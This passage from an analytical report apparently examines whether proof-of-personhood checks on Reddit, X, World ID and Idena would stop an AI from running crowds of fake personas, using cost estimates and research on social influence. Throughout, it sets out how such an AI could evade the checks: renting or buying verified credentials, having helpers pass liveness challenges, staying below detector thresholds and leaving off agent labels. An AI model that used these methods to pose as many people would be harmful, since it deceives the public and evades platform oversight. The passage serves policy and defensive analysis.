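| Rented at Idena's higher reward | $14 per round | $300,000 |

On these figures, verification multiplies the cost by about 2.6 to 100. I put little weight on the low end because it leaves out the costs of recruiters, payment fees and holders who drop out. Even the high end is $3.6 million a year, which a government could easily pay.

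Recruiting people may be a bigger obstacle than paying to rent their identities. Software can quickly open thousands of unverified accounts, but someone has to find and keep 10,000 people to control 10,000 verified ones. One Indonesian operator's pool on Idena grew past 1,400 accounts and then collapsed, all within about a year.

### Resale of World IDs and verified accounts

In May 2023, World, then called Worldcoin, had about 1.7 million sign-ups and a problem with resold credentials. Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were paying as little as $30 for credentials from Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. The company said buyers had obtained verified World IDs, not iris scans. It told The Block that somebody had paid people to sign up and had the credentials sent to another person's app. The buyer therefore held the credential from the start, much as Idena's operators held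 their recruits' keys.

The company reported "a few hundred instances" of the problem, which can include only the cases it noticed. In 2026 the pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. Without a count of accounts sold, the allegation is little help in estimating the size of the market.

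At $30 each, 10,000 World IDs would cost $300,000. Spread over a year, that is $25,000 a month, close to the price of renting at Russian wages. But $30 was the lowest reported price, and 10,000 World IDs were 0.6% of all that existed at the time. Buying that many would probably have driven the price up.

Sellers also offer accounts at banks and payment companies, which are generally required by law to check customers' identities. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists sites that advertise such "verified" accounts alongside ordinary email accounts that start at about $1.37. An advertisement doesn't prove that an account works, or show whether its first owner sold it, lost control of it or was fictitious.

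Many of the identities on sale are stolen. In January 2026, Biometric Update reported that criminals could buy a scan of an identity document with a matching selfie, singly or in bulk, for about the price of a takeaway meal each. The victim isn't paid and may not find out for a long time. This is a serious weakness for any service that accepts uploaded documents, but less so for an issuer that sees people in person, since a thief with a stolen passport doesn't have the owner's irises.

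### Ways to take a credential back

A buyer should pay less for a credential that the seller can reclaim. World's white paper promised that people could have their World ID reissued by returning to an Orb, the company's iris scanner, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found no sign that this worked as of December 2023. The version World released in April 2026 lets users change their keys. The ability to reclaim a credential discourages buying more than renting, because someone who pays by the fortnight loses at most a fortnight's rent.

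Recovery reduces privacy, since the issuer must keep enough biometric data to recognise the returning holder. It also gives attackers a new way to steal a credential. Someone who had a copy of Ann's iris data and could fool the scanner might get her credential reissued to themselves and lock her out.

When an issuer revokes a credential, it removes the credential from its list so that the holder can't use it to produce new proofs. Accounts already opened with it stay open until the service asks for a fresh proof. The issuer also needs a reason to suspect that the holder has rented the credential out. The obvious evidence is how the accounts behave, but the credential was meant to stop anyone from connecting a person's accounts at different services. To look for rented credentials, the issuer would need some of the information it promised not to have, and a mistake would shut out someone who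 has no second credential.

World has tried to prevent some transfers at sign-up by changing its in-person process and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. A more ambitious approach is to check the holder's face when the credential is used. World proposed in its white paper to do this on the user's own phone, but conceded that nobody can be sure what code the phone is running or whether the camera image is real. Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes a newer feature called "human continuity", which checks that the same person is present across several sessions.

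A person who rents out their verified identity can pass face checks in person, but each check adds to the account's running cost. Suppose a check takes one minute and the holder earns the Russian wage of $2.18 an hour, or 3.6 cents a minute. One check a day on 10,000 accounts would add about $10,900 a month. Checking every post, at ten posts a day per account, would add about $109,000 a month. That expense starts to be significant, and the operator would also need holders who were available whenever the AI wanted to post. But an honest user who posted as often would spend ten minutes a day on face checks, and the service could record when each person was at their device.

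Cryptographers have proposed another remedy, a proof that the holder has unrestricted use of the secret key. Ann could not then assure a buyer that she would never use the key herself, which makes the sale less attractive. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that the proof shows somebody has the key, but not who, and on Idena the pool operator often had it.

### Leaks, defections and police attention

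Each person who lends an identity is also a possible witness. If each has a small chance *q* of exposing the operation in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that *n* people all keep quiet is

(1 − q)^n

If *q* is one in a thousand, an invented figure, the chance of getting through the month unexposed is 90% for a group of 100, 37% for a group of 1,000 and about one in 22,000 for a group of 10,000. Software accounts carry no such risk, so the risk of exposure may restrain a large operator more than the rent does.

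Idena suggests that *q* can be very low, though. Its pools ran for years with hundreds of members and hardly a complaint. Members who solve puzzles for a few coins without knowing the purpose have little to reveal. An operator can also recruit through intermediaries, so that a leak exposes only one group. Still, nobody on Idena faced a penalty for running a pool, and several operators talked about theirs openly. One Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part. A covert political campaign would attract more attention from journalists and the police.

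Defection also costs the pool operator money. One operator on Idena publicly complained of theft when, as far as the ledger showed, a member had obtained the account's key and left with the pooled earnings. Such cases were rare there. On a social network, a holder who took an account back could also tell its followers who had been writing the posts.

Payments can connect accounts that otherwise have nothing in common. Ohlhaver and colleagues used money transfers on a public ledger to work out that some of Idena's 31 largest pools shared an operator. A social network would not normally see who pays its users, but a bank or the police might.

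### Could each extra identity cost more than the last?

Buterin's 2025 proposal that *N* identities should cost *N*² would defeat most crowds of rented identities. In a 2019 post that Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, he wrote more loosely that a second identity should be much harder to get than a first, but that making it impossible is unachievable and might do harm.

A rental market would produce Buterin's quadratic cost by itself if the number of people willing to rent out their identities rose in proportion to the rent. Suppose 1,000 people would accept $1 a month, 2,000 would accept $2 and 10,000 would accept $10. An operator who pays everyone the going rate would spend $1,000 a month on 1,000 identities and $100,000 on 10,000, which is a hundred times as much for ten times the identities.

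The condition probably fails at the scale an influence campaign would want. If millions of people would accept 36 cents for half an hour, the ten-thousandth holder costs no more than the first, and the total cost rises only in proportion to the number of holders. Global differences in income keep the price per identity nearly constant, at least up to that scale. The price would rise faster for a service that admitted only residents of one rich country, but such a service would also shut out most of the world.

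No working system makes *N* identities cost *N*². The closest schemes in use add up many weak signals. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, gives the example of Human Passport, which combines evidence from a person's existing accounts into a score that helps protect grant rounds against Sybil attacks. Someone who has used up their own accounts on one identity would struggle to assemble a second, but an operator who buys accounts in bulk would pay the same for the second bundle as for the first.

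Idena limited the voting power of pools by giving each declared pool one vote in place of its members' separate votes. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside any pool made up 27% of the total and had 89% of the votes, enough to pass a rule change against the pool operators' interests. The networks of two of the three largest operators later stopped operating after reforms of this kind.

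This worked because operators cared more about rewards than votes, and declaring a pool saved them money. They could have withdrawn their accounts and recovered the votes after three rounds. But an AI that wants to look like a crowd gains nothing from declaring that its personas belong together, and would pay to avoid doing so.

### Lending a credential to an AI agent

Some transfers are lawful and useful. Ann may want an AI agent to book her travel or answer routine messages, and the operator of a website that blocks bots may want to know that the agent acts for a real person. World's AgentKit lets a verified person's agents act under that person's World ID, and other tools serve the same purpose. In 2024, Adler and colleagues listed this kind of delegation among the benefits of personhood credentials.

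Whether a limit then applies to people or to agents depends on what the service counts. If it counts credentials, all of Ann's agents share one account or one quota, and a ban on one applies to the rest. If it gives every agent an account of its own, the number of accounts is

people × agents per person

and the cap on people restricts the total only as far as the second factor allows. On Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, registered agents outnumbered owners by 88 to 1. At that ratio, 10,000 agents would need just 114 people. Even if each of them got the higher Idena reward of $14 a fortnight, the rent would be about $3,400 a month, hardly more than the cost of 10,000 unverified accounts.

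Counting credentials avoids that collapse, but a service that accepts delegation can't tell whether an agent works for Ann or whether Ann has rented her credential to somebody else's AI. The agent has the same permission either way. Delegation also makes renting easier, since Ann no longer has to give up her key, which a cautious person might refuse to do. On Idena, large pools nearly tripled their share of accounts in the year after declared delegation began. Rising membership and the price of the token may have contributed, but the obvious explanation is that delegation made pooling easier.

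A service could require AI agents to carry a label and give them less weight than people in votes and rankings. Readers could then recognize the agents that follow the rule. But a person paid to let an AI use their verified identity could omit the label and present the AI's posts as their own.

### Hiring people to speak

An operator doesn't need to borrow a credential if it hires people to post under their own names. These people have real faces and histories, and perhaps real friends, and they pass every identity check because their identities are real. An AI could write the posts for them to publish.

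In its August 2026 threat report, Meta says that influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. It compares the actors it investigates to markets of specialists who each sell one service. A freelancer at the end of a chain of contractors may not know who the client is, and neither a platform nor a personhood credential is likely to reveal the client's identity. An AI could be the client if it had money and somebody to pay on its behalf.

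Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour may not cover these people either, because it concerns networks that use false identities to mislead people. A local who posts a paid opinion under their own name deceives readers about the motive and payment, but not about who is speaking. Meta can still act if it finds false accounts elsewhere in the network or a connection to an operation it has already removed.

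Hired speakers cost more than rented credentials because the operator pays for their working time. An hour a day at the Russian wage comes to about $65 a month per person, or $654,000 a month for 10,000 people. Few campaigns would want that many. A smaller group of people whom others already know could be better value, and supporters who believe a message will repeat it for free.

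## Where must users prove that they are human, and what do the checks prove?

Only networks that require users to prove they are human force an operator to rent credentials or hire speakers. As of the end of 2026, Reddit and X require this proof only from accounts they already suspect, and most of the proofs they accept don't show whether a person has other accounts.

### Checks on Reddit, X and Tinder

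Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its human verification policy on 25 March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit can ask an account that shows signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, to confirm that a person runs it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Jacobs, in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, lists the proofs Reddit plans to accept: passkeys, face unlock on the user's own device, World ID and, where the law demands it, government documents. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that at launch Reddit relied only on passkeys and Face ID "for now", and expected to prompt users only in "rare" cases.

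According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, permitted bots carry an "App" label, which Reddit began moving to their profiles on 31 March. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users see them. Like Meta's removal totals, this figure doesn't show how many false accounts remain.

By July, Reddit was also examining new accounts as they opened and using language models to look for coordinated posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Reddit cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land. Cancelling votes reduces what false accounts can achieve even if Reddit never learns who runs them.

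On 29 October, Huffman confirmed that Reddit would restrict logged-out browsing, starting with tests outside the United States. Centrum.cz's *Reddit omezí přístup bez účtu. Diskuse z Googlu ale mají zůstat dostupné* (2026) reports that users will not have to prove their identity. The change mainly affects readers and software that copies Reddit's data, since people already needed an account to post.

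On 8 October 2026, X announced a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is at the device at that moment. X says the check may follow "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). Users submit a selfie video or unlock the device with their face or fingerprint. They will soon also be able to wave a hand at the camera instead, according to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026).

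X publishes too little data for outsiders to tell how well its check works. Many users reported seeing fewer bots that week, but Garbage Day's *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away* describes several competing explanations. Ukraine had begun bombing data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex on the same day, and President Zelenskyy credited the strikes. The traffic figures behind that claim counted web-indexing software rather than social media accounts. X also said that it had deleted over 13,000 accounts associated with foreign influence operations around the US midterm elections. Garbage Day had evidence that X was using liveness checks before it announced them, so even a clear drop in bots on 8 October would be hard to attribute to the check.

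Tinder added World ID in April 2026, as The Block reports, and offers verified users a badge. It has also required new users in some places to record a video selfie, which it compares with other accounts to find people with more than one. A dating app has a stronger reason to run such checks than a discussion forum, because its users expect to meet the person in the photo.

Digg, which hoped to rival Reddit, closed its app in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* attributes the closure to a failure to contain bots, and Digg gave the same reason. But a young competitor to a much larger site can fail for other reasons, so the case is weak evidence that bots alone can force a network to close.

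### What a passkey or a selfie establishes

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one kept on the user's device and a public one stored by the website. To check the user, the website sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, which the website never receives, and the device signs the number with the private key. Each account has its own pair of keys, so fifty accounts on one phone have fifty unrelated pairs. Huffman conceded in his announcement that a passkey doesn't prove individuality and shows only that "a human probably did something".

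The table assumes that each check works as intended.

| Check | A person was present | The same person is present now | The person has no other account | The person wrote the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Probably | Someone who can unlock the same device | No | No |
| Device face unlock | Yes | Someone whose face the device knows | No | No |
| Selfie video | Yes | Only if the service compares it with an earlier image | Only if the service compares it with all its users | No |
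| Identity document and selfie | Yes | Only if the service repeats the check | Only if the service can recognise a document it has seen before | No |
| World ID with an iris scan | Yes, at enrolment | Only with a fresh face check | Yes, if the service allows one account per credential | No |

Commercial selfie checks differ in which of these claims they test. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* describes a product that tests whether a real person is in front of a camera, with face matching as an optional later step. Google's *Introducing selfie for sign-in* describes a check that matches faces by comparing a new video with one the user saved earlier. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that Meta compares a selfie with the photos on the same profile, then deletes the numerical description of the face. Deleting the description protects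 the user, but it also prevents Meta from using it to recognise the same face on another account.

UA.News' *Zoom і фінансові компанії додадуть перевірку World ID* lists three levels of World ID proof. The highest uses an iris scan, the middle one uses government documents, and the lowest uses a selfie. A forum that accepted the lowest level would learn that someone was present, but could not use it to limit that person to one account.

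Presence checks can still slow an operator down. Suppose a platform challenges each of an operator's 10,000 accounts once a month, and a helper needs ten seconds to pass each challenge. The work takes about 28 hours a month and costs $61 at the Russian wage of $2.18 an hour. An AI with no helper and no way to fake the check would lose every account the platform challenged, but one helper could keep all 10,000 active. The platform might notice thousands of accounts on one phone, but it would do so through device tracking, which doesn't require presence checks.

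None of the checks shows who wrote a post. A person can unlock a phone and then paste in text from a language model. Slashdot reports that Reddit's own rules allow this, although individual forums may forbid it.

### Why a check on suspects depends on the detector

If a platform checks only accounts that its detector flags, a false account that never looks suspicious never faces the check. Suppose the detector flags a share *d* of false accounts, and a share *f* of those fail the check. Then

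share of false accounts stopped = d × f

If the detector flags 20% of false accounts (*d*) and the check stops 90% of those flagged (*f*), the platform stops 18% of false accounts. A perfect check would raise that only to 20%, while a detector that flagged twice as many false accounts would raise it to 36%.

The check lets a platform use its detector more freely, because a person flagged by mistake loses a few seconds instead of an account. But Reddit had 53.5 million logged-in users a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to Centrum.cz, so a detector that flagged just 1% of them would still interrupt 535,000 people. If prompts are as rare as Huffman promised, Reddit must be leaving many mildly suspicious accounts alone.

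Reddit's new policy probably would not have stopped the University of Zurich's experiment. The experiment's dozens of accounts posted about 1,700 comments in four months, an average of less than one a day each, so their posting speed would not have exposed them. If Reddit had checked an account anyway, a researcher could have passed the check by unlocking a phone.

### South Korea's real-name rule and China's registration

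From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify every user's identity before letting them post, generally by matching a name to a resident registration number, which the state issues to every citizen. The rule first covered sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 those with more than 100,000. Users could still post under a nickname.

The government wanted to reduce abuse, so the best-known studies measured abuse rather than how many accounts each person held. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages to 13.0% in the first year. A 2012 study by Cho, Kim and Acquisti found that swearing and similar language fell by up to 30%. The effect was strongest among people who posted only one or two comments, while heavy commenters hardly changed. An influence campaign's accounts are probably more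 like the heavy commenters.

The rule didn't prevent organised manipulation either. In 2017, South Korea's National Intelligence Service admitted that it had run up to 30 teams to sway opinion online in the years before the 2012 presidential election, partly while the rule was in force. Such teams could use people with genuine registration numbers, or post on foreign networks such as Twitter, which the rule didn't cover. The rule may still have reduced the number of false accounts, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

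South Korea's real-name rule had drawbacks. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two online services in a country of some 50 million people. In August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found no clear reduction in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that the rule restricted free speech.

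China still requires platforms to verify users' real identities, as its Cybersecurity Law has since 2017. Platforms usually do this through a phone number registered to an identity document. Weibo, a network similar to X, had begun registering users' real names in 2012, though it enforced this unevenly. A 2013 study by Fu, Chan and Chau found signs that registration discouraged some Weibo users from writing about social and political subjects.

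A real-name rule doesn't stop the government that enforces it from flooding the discussion through people who post on its behalf. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017, from the leaked emails of a local propaganda office, that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Government employees wrote most of the posts in the leak.

The effect of identifying account holders is hard to isolate in either country, because South Koreans were taking up smartphones and foreign social networks during the same years, and China censors posts as well as registering their authors. Still, both cases show that identification does little against a campaign that has real people to post for it, though they provide much less evidence about an AI without such people.

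### Age checks in the UK, Australia and the United States

Newer laws require platforms to check users' ages. Since July 2025, sites in the UK have had to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. Since December 2025, large social networks in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Some US states have their own rules. According to Social Media Today, Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, has said that the site needs to find out both whether its users are human and, in certain places, whether they are adults.

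An age check could also limit how many accounts each person can verify if the platform kept a code for every document and rejected repeats. But Reddit keeps only a user's verification status and date of birth, according to FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. A date of birth can't show whether one adult has verified several accounts, because many adults share it. If the birth dates of the UK's roughly 55 million adults were spread evenly over 80 years, about 1,900 adults would share each one.

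Many accounts also never face an age check. In the UK, a user who only discusses politics may never open the restricted material that requires one. In Australia, a platform can infer that a user is an adult from other evidence, such as how long the account has existed, and an AI's persona can easily behave like an adult. Still, the laws make it more common to show a face or a document online, and governments could later ask platforms to use the same systems to limit how many accounts each person has.

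The privacy campaigners at Open Rights Group object in *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* (February 2026) that people in Britain may have to submit facial scans to use core internet services. The group also objects to the investors behind the company that carries out many of these checks. Reddit's rule of keeping only two facts addresses part of the privacy concern, but users still have to trust the company that sees their face or passport.

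### Should everyone have to prove they are human?

Biometric Update reports that Alex Blania, World's co-founder, expects proof of personhood to become "the gate for almost any transaction on the internet". He has an obvious commercial interest, but Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, who have no such product to sell, also want proof that each account belongs to a unique human. The main argument for checking everybody is that it doesn't depend on a bot detector. Accounts that rarely post, or that operators keep unused for later, would face the same check as a bot that posts every minute.

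Huffman argues for checking only suspicious accounts. He wants to confirm that a person is behind an account without learning who it is, and thinks the best long-term systems would ideally need no ID. Buterin's objection to one identity per person is more fundamental, because it applies even if nobody sees a name. A Reddit user who asks about an illness or an abusive partner from a second account has good reason to agree with him.

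Universal checks would also exclude people who have no official identification, and many who have it would leave rather than show it. Even if all of World's roughly 18 million members used Reddit daily, requiring an iris-based World ID would shut out at least 35 million of Reddit's 53.5 million daily logged-in users. A network that depends on advertising is unlikely to accept losing so many users unless the law forces its competitors to require the same checks.

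Data breaches are a risk even when a platform hires a contractor to check users. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, said that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal decisions about their age. Systems that confirm a fact without keeping the document reduce this risk, but enforcing a limit of one account per person still requires keeping some data.

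People debating these checks often confuse the choice of whom to check with the choice of what to check for. Asking every user to unlock a phone would inconvenience everyone without limiting how many accounts each person could hold. If a platform instead required an iris-based credential only from suspicious accounts, the limit would apply only to the accounts its detector found. A hard cap requires checking that every user is a unique person, which is also the option that most reduces anonymity and access.

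A forum could avoid some of that harm by letting anyone post but counting votes only from accounts that have passed a uniqueness check. People who needed anonymity could still post, and false accounts could no longer push a post up the page. But false accounts could still fill the replies, and readers might take a long run of approving comments as seriously as a high score.

### How much discussion has no uniqueness check?

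Nobody publishes the share of online discussion that takes place behind a uniqueness check, but World's membership suggests the share is small. More than 5 billion people use social media, by common estimates. Even if all 18 million people with World's proof used it on every network, they would make up less than 0.4% of users. Most networks don't accept the credential, and those that do rarely require it.

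Some smaller services go further. In November 2026, the company Solo announced a check for the social video app JellyJelly that is meant to confirm that every account belongs to a unique person (NewsBreak, *Solo brings human verification to Venmo co-founder's JellyJelly app*, 2026). The source is Solo's own press release, so the claim still needs independent testing.

The largest networks prohibit duplicate accounts but don't check every user for them. Facebook allows one personal account per person under its terms, but it does not compare every newcomer's face or documents with those of all existing users. Chinese platforms identify far more of their users, but one person can register several phone numbers. Outside China, accounts that have never passed a uniqueness check can join nearly all public discussion on large networks.

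## How much influence does each extra identity add, and what can an AI do without any?

Because most networks do so little to check accounts, an AI could probably get thousands of them into public discussion, but the thousandth may add little to the influence of the first 999. Experiments in small groups have repeatedly found that people respond to how many others seem to agree with a view. But the most detailed study of a large covert operation found almost no change in the opinions or votes of the people who received its posts.

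### The effect of one false vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reported a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly gave each new comment one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote. The next reader of a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next reader of an untouched comment. After further votes from real users, the comments given a false upvote had final ratings 25% higher on average than untouched comments.

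False votes against a comment had no such lasting effect. MIT News quotes Aral's explanation that people are more sceptical of negative judgments and more likely to correct them. The herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

The first false identity therefore helps an operator a lot in pushing a comment up a page, because real users add most of the votes after it. The experiment doesn't show what a second or a hundredth false vote would add. It also measured only votes, which take readers almost no effort, and somebody who votes for a comment may not have changed their mind about its subject. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who took no part in the experiment, asked whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to that site.

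### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and asked both to name a face in a picture. The researchers paid them if their answers matched and fined them if not. Each member saw only their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on a single name.

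The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates were less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, 72% to 100% did. In one pair of otherwise similar groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one more confederate.

An extra identity may add almost no influence while the group of false identities is small, a great deal when the group is close to the tipping point, and little after that. The researchers' mathematical model puts the tipping point at about 24% of a large population. Above 1,000 people, that share hardly depends on the population's size, so the number of false identities needed grows roughly in proportion to the population.

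Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold falls if people remember only their last few encounters and rises slightly if they are somewhat attached to the old convention. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) gives a range of 10% to 40% from earlier work and suggests that much smaller groups may sometimes be enough. Centola's experiment also made switching easy, since people have no convictions about what to name a face and everyone earned money by matching. By contrast, people who change their minds about abortion or immigration may lose friends.

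### One, three or five AI voices

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and told them that the agents were AI. Everyone read the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of agents.

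Three agents that disagreed with a participant moved the participant's opinion 0.51 points towards their own on a six-point scale. With one agent, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. The difference between one and three agents is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a conversation of this length. Five agents did no better than three, and more people in that group rejected the arguments and moved further away. Participants in the five-agent group were about seven years younger on average, and Song and colleagues found younger people easier to influence, so age is unlikely to explain why the effect stopped growing.

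However, the number of agents made a difference for video games but not for self-driving cars. When the agents agreed with a participant, five of them strengthened the participant's opinion more than three did, so larger groups of agents may still help harden views people already hold. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between three agents and five.

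In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied how much they agreed. Their 127 participants, from the UK and the US, discussed one question of fact and one of values over four rounds. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two supported them. The third version began the same way, but the two supporters then changed sides one after the other.

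On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the version where agents switched sides. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. But these figures include movement in either direction, and a test that accounted for direction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Some participants moved away from the agents. Those who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their own view.

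Participants who watched the supporters change sides ended up more confident than those who faced a single dissenter to the end, although the switch itself was not new evidence. An AI with many personas could stage such switches, but some participants became suspicious when agents changed sides without explaining why. None of the versions gave the participant a steady ally against a hostile majority, as real forums often do.

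Some newer experiments mix people and AI agents in the same group, which is closer to a forum that AI personas have joined. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents from none to 75%. This design is well suited to measuring what each extra agent adds, but the experiment had only 12 human participants at a share of 50% and six at 75%. Participants also had to agree on a description with a partner, which is more like agreeing on a name than agreeing on a political question.

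*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compares networks of people with networks in which AI agents hold half the places. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) makes four AI agents available in each mixed discussion and asks people afterwards whether they think any participant was an AI. Its first wave ran in November 2026. Both designs fix the number or share of agents, so they can measure the effect of a group of agents but not the effect of adding one more.

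### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

Laboratory groups are small and attentive, but Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for effects on ordinary users during a real campaign. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users between April and October 2016 and later found out how those users had voted. They also collected the posts of every account these users followed and searched them for material from accounts that Twitter later linked to Russia.

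In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most people received far fewer than four. Over the whole campaign, 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. If exposure was as concentrated in the last month, the other 90% received an average of about one Russian post every 11 days.

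Exposure was just as unequal across accounts. The most successful 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the material that reached respondents' feeds, so an average account in that 1% got about 800 times as much exposure as an average account among the rest. An operator who knew in advance which accounts would succeed could have run only those and kept most of its reach. Operators seldom know this, so they create extra accounts partly to have more chances of a successful one, and a limit on identities would reduce those chances.

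Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinion. Their estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for positions on political issues, and they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of opinion and polarisation. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Donald Trump, whom the operation favoured, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, one of three close states that would together have given Hillary Clinton the election. But the estimate covers only Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so any direct effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller.

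The study has several limits:

- **Choice of audience:** nobody assigned the posts at random. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, and most of them needed no persuading to vote for Trump.
- **Attention:** the researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a feed, but not which ones people read.
- **Coverage:** the study covered only Twitter, and left out Facebook and the hacking of Democratic emails.
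- **Indirect effects:** news of the operation may have damaged trust in elections more than its posts did.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that some operators of AI swarms may welcome exposure, because people who learn that much of a discussion is false can come to distrust all of it. Such an operation could succeed without persuading anyone of its message, and a well-publicised takedown might help it.

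### Coordinated accounts and retweets

A crowd of fake accounts can also fail to persuade people because hardly anyone shares its posts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured how well coordinated accounts spread material on Twitter. Their first method uses retweet cascades, which are trees showing who retweeted a post from whom. For each cascade, they counted the ordinary users who retweeted directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved from any positions in the tree.

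If three coordinated accounts led two ordinary users to retweet a post, but three accounts in the best positions in the retweet tree would have led six, the coordinated accounts score 33%. Across 4,116 cascades from the UK's 2019 general election, coordinated accounts sometimes scored well in small cascades. In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, the typical score fell to about 10%.

Di Marco and colleagues' second method simulates how a post would spread through networks built from the retweets of known state-backed campaigns. Each user who shares the post has a single 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. They compared the campaigns' own accounts with an equal number of accounts from the well-connected core of the same network. In most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those of Ecuador and Cuba, the campaigns' accounts reached at least as many people as the core accounts.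 In campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand, they generally reached fewer.

Campaigns with more accounts did not do noticeably better on this comparison (the correlation was 0.14). The accounts' position in the network seems to have mattered more. But each comparison used equal numbers of accounts, so it doesn't rule out that adding more would have helped. The 2019 data may also include sincere activists, because researchers selected accounts that behaved alike without knowing whether they were fake. Both methods estimate reach, and a person who retweets a post may already have agreed with it.

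### Why small groups and national campaigns give different results

The source being tested supplied a much larger share of what people read in the experiments than in the 2016 study. Song and colleagues' participants heard only from the AI agents. In the 2016 feeds, Russian accounts supplied four of about 145 daily posts from the three sources, or less than 3%. To supply a quarter, they would have needed 47 posts a day in the average feed, nearly 12 times as many. Counting posts from friends would raise that number further.

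The topics also differed, and it is easier to change someone's view on whether video games cause violence than their choice of president after months of campaigning. The experiments paid people to follow the conversation and measured their opinions within minutes, while Twitter users could scroll past anything that bored them. Experimenters chose at random who heard which voices, whereas the Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

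These differences would all make effects larger in the experiments, so the two sets of results are compatible. A false crowd seems most likely to work when it makes up much of what someone reads about a subject and they have no settled view on it. That is more likely with a local planning dispute, a new technology or a little-known candidate than with a presidential election.

### A group of 50 people and a national platform

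If a reader sees *m* real comments and *n* false ones, the false share is

n / (n + m)

With nine real comments under a post, the first false comment makes up 10% of the total. The tenth raises the false share from 50% to 52.6%. Each extra identity in the same conversation therefore adds less to that share than the one before, even before the reader becomes bored or suspicious. An operator with many identities would usually do better to spread them over many conversations.

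The number needed to form a given share of a whole community depends on its size. If a community has *h* real members and a false crowd must make up a share *s* of the total, the crowd needs

c = h × s / (1 − s)

identities. The table compares a group of 50 real people with a platform of 51 million, which is Eady and colleagues' rough estimate of the number of American Twitter users in 2016. It uses Centola and colleagues' threshold of 25%, and the 10% and 40% from other work.

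| Share needed | Identities for 50 people | Identities for 51 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5.7 million |
| 25% | 17 | 17 million |
| 40% | 34 | 34 million |

In the earlier upkeep example, replacing and running each account cost 6 cents a day. At that rate, 17 identities cost about $1 a day and 17 million cost about $1 million a day. Proof of personhood would widen the gap. Renting 17 credentials at the higher Idena reward of $14 a fortnight would cost about $510 a month, which many people could afford, but renting 17 million would require nearly as many people as World has enrolled.

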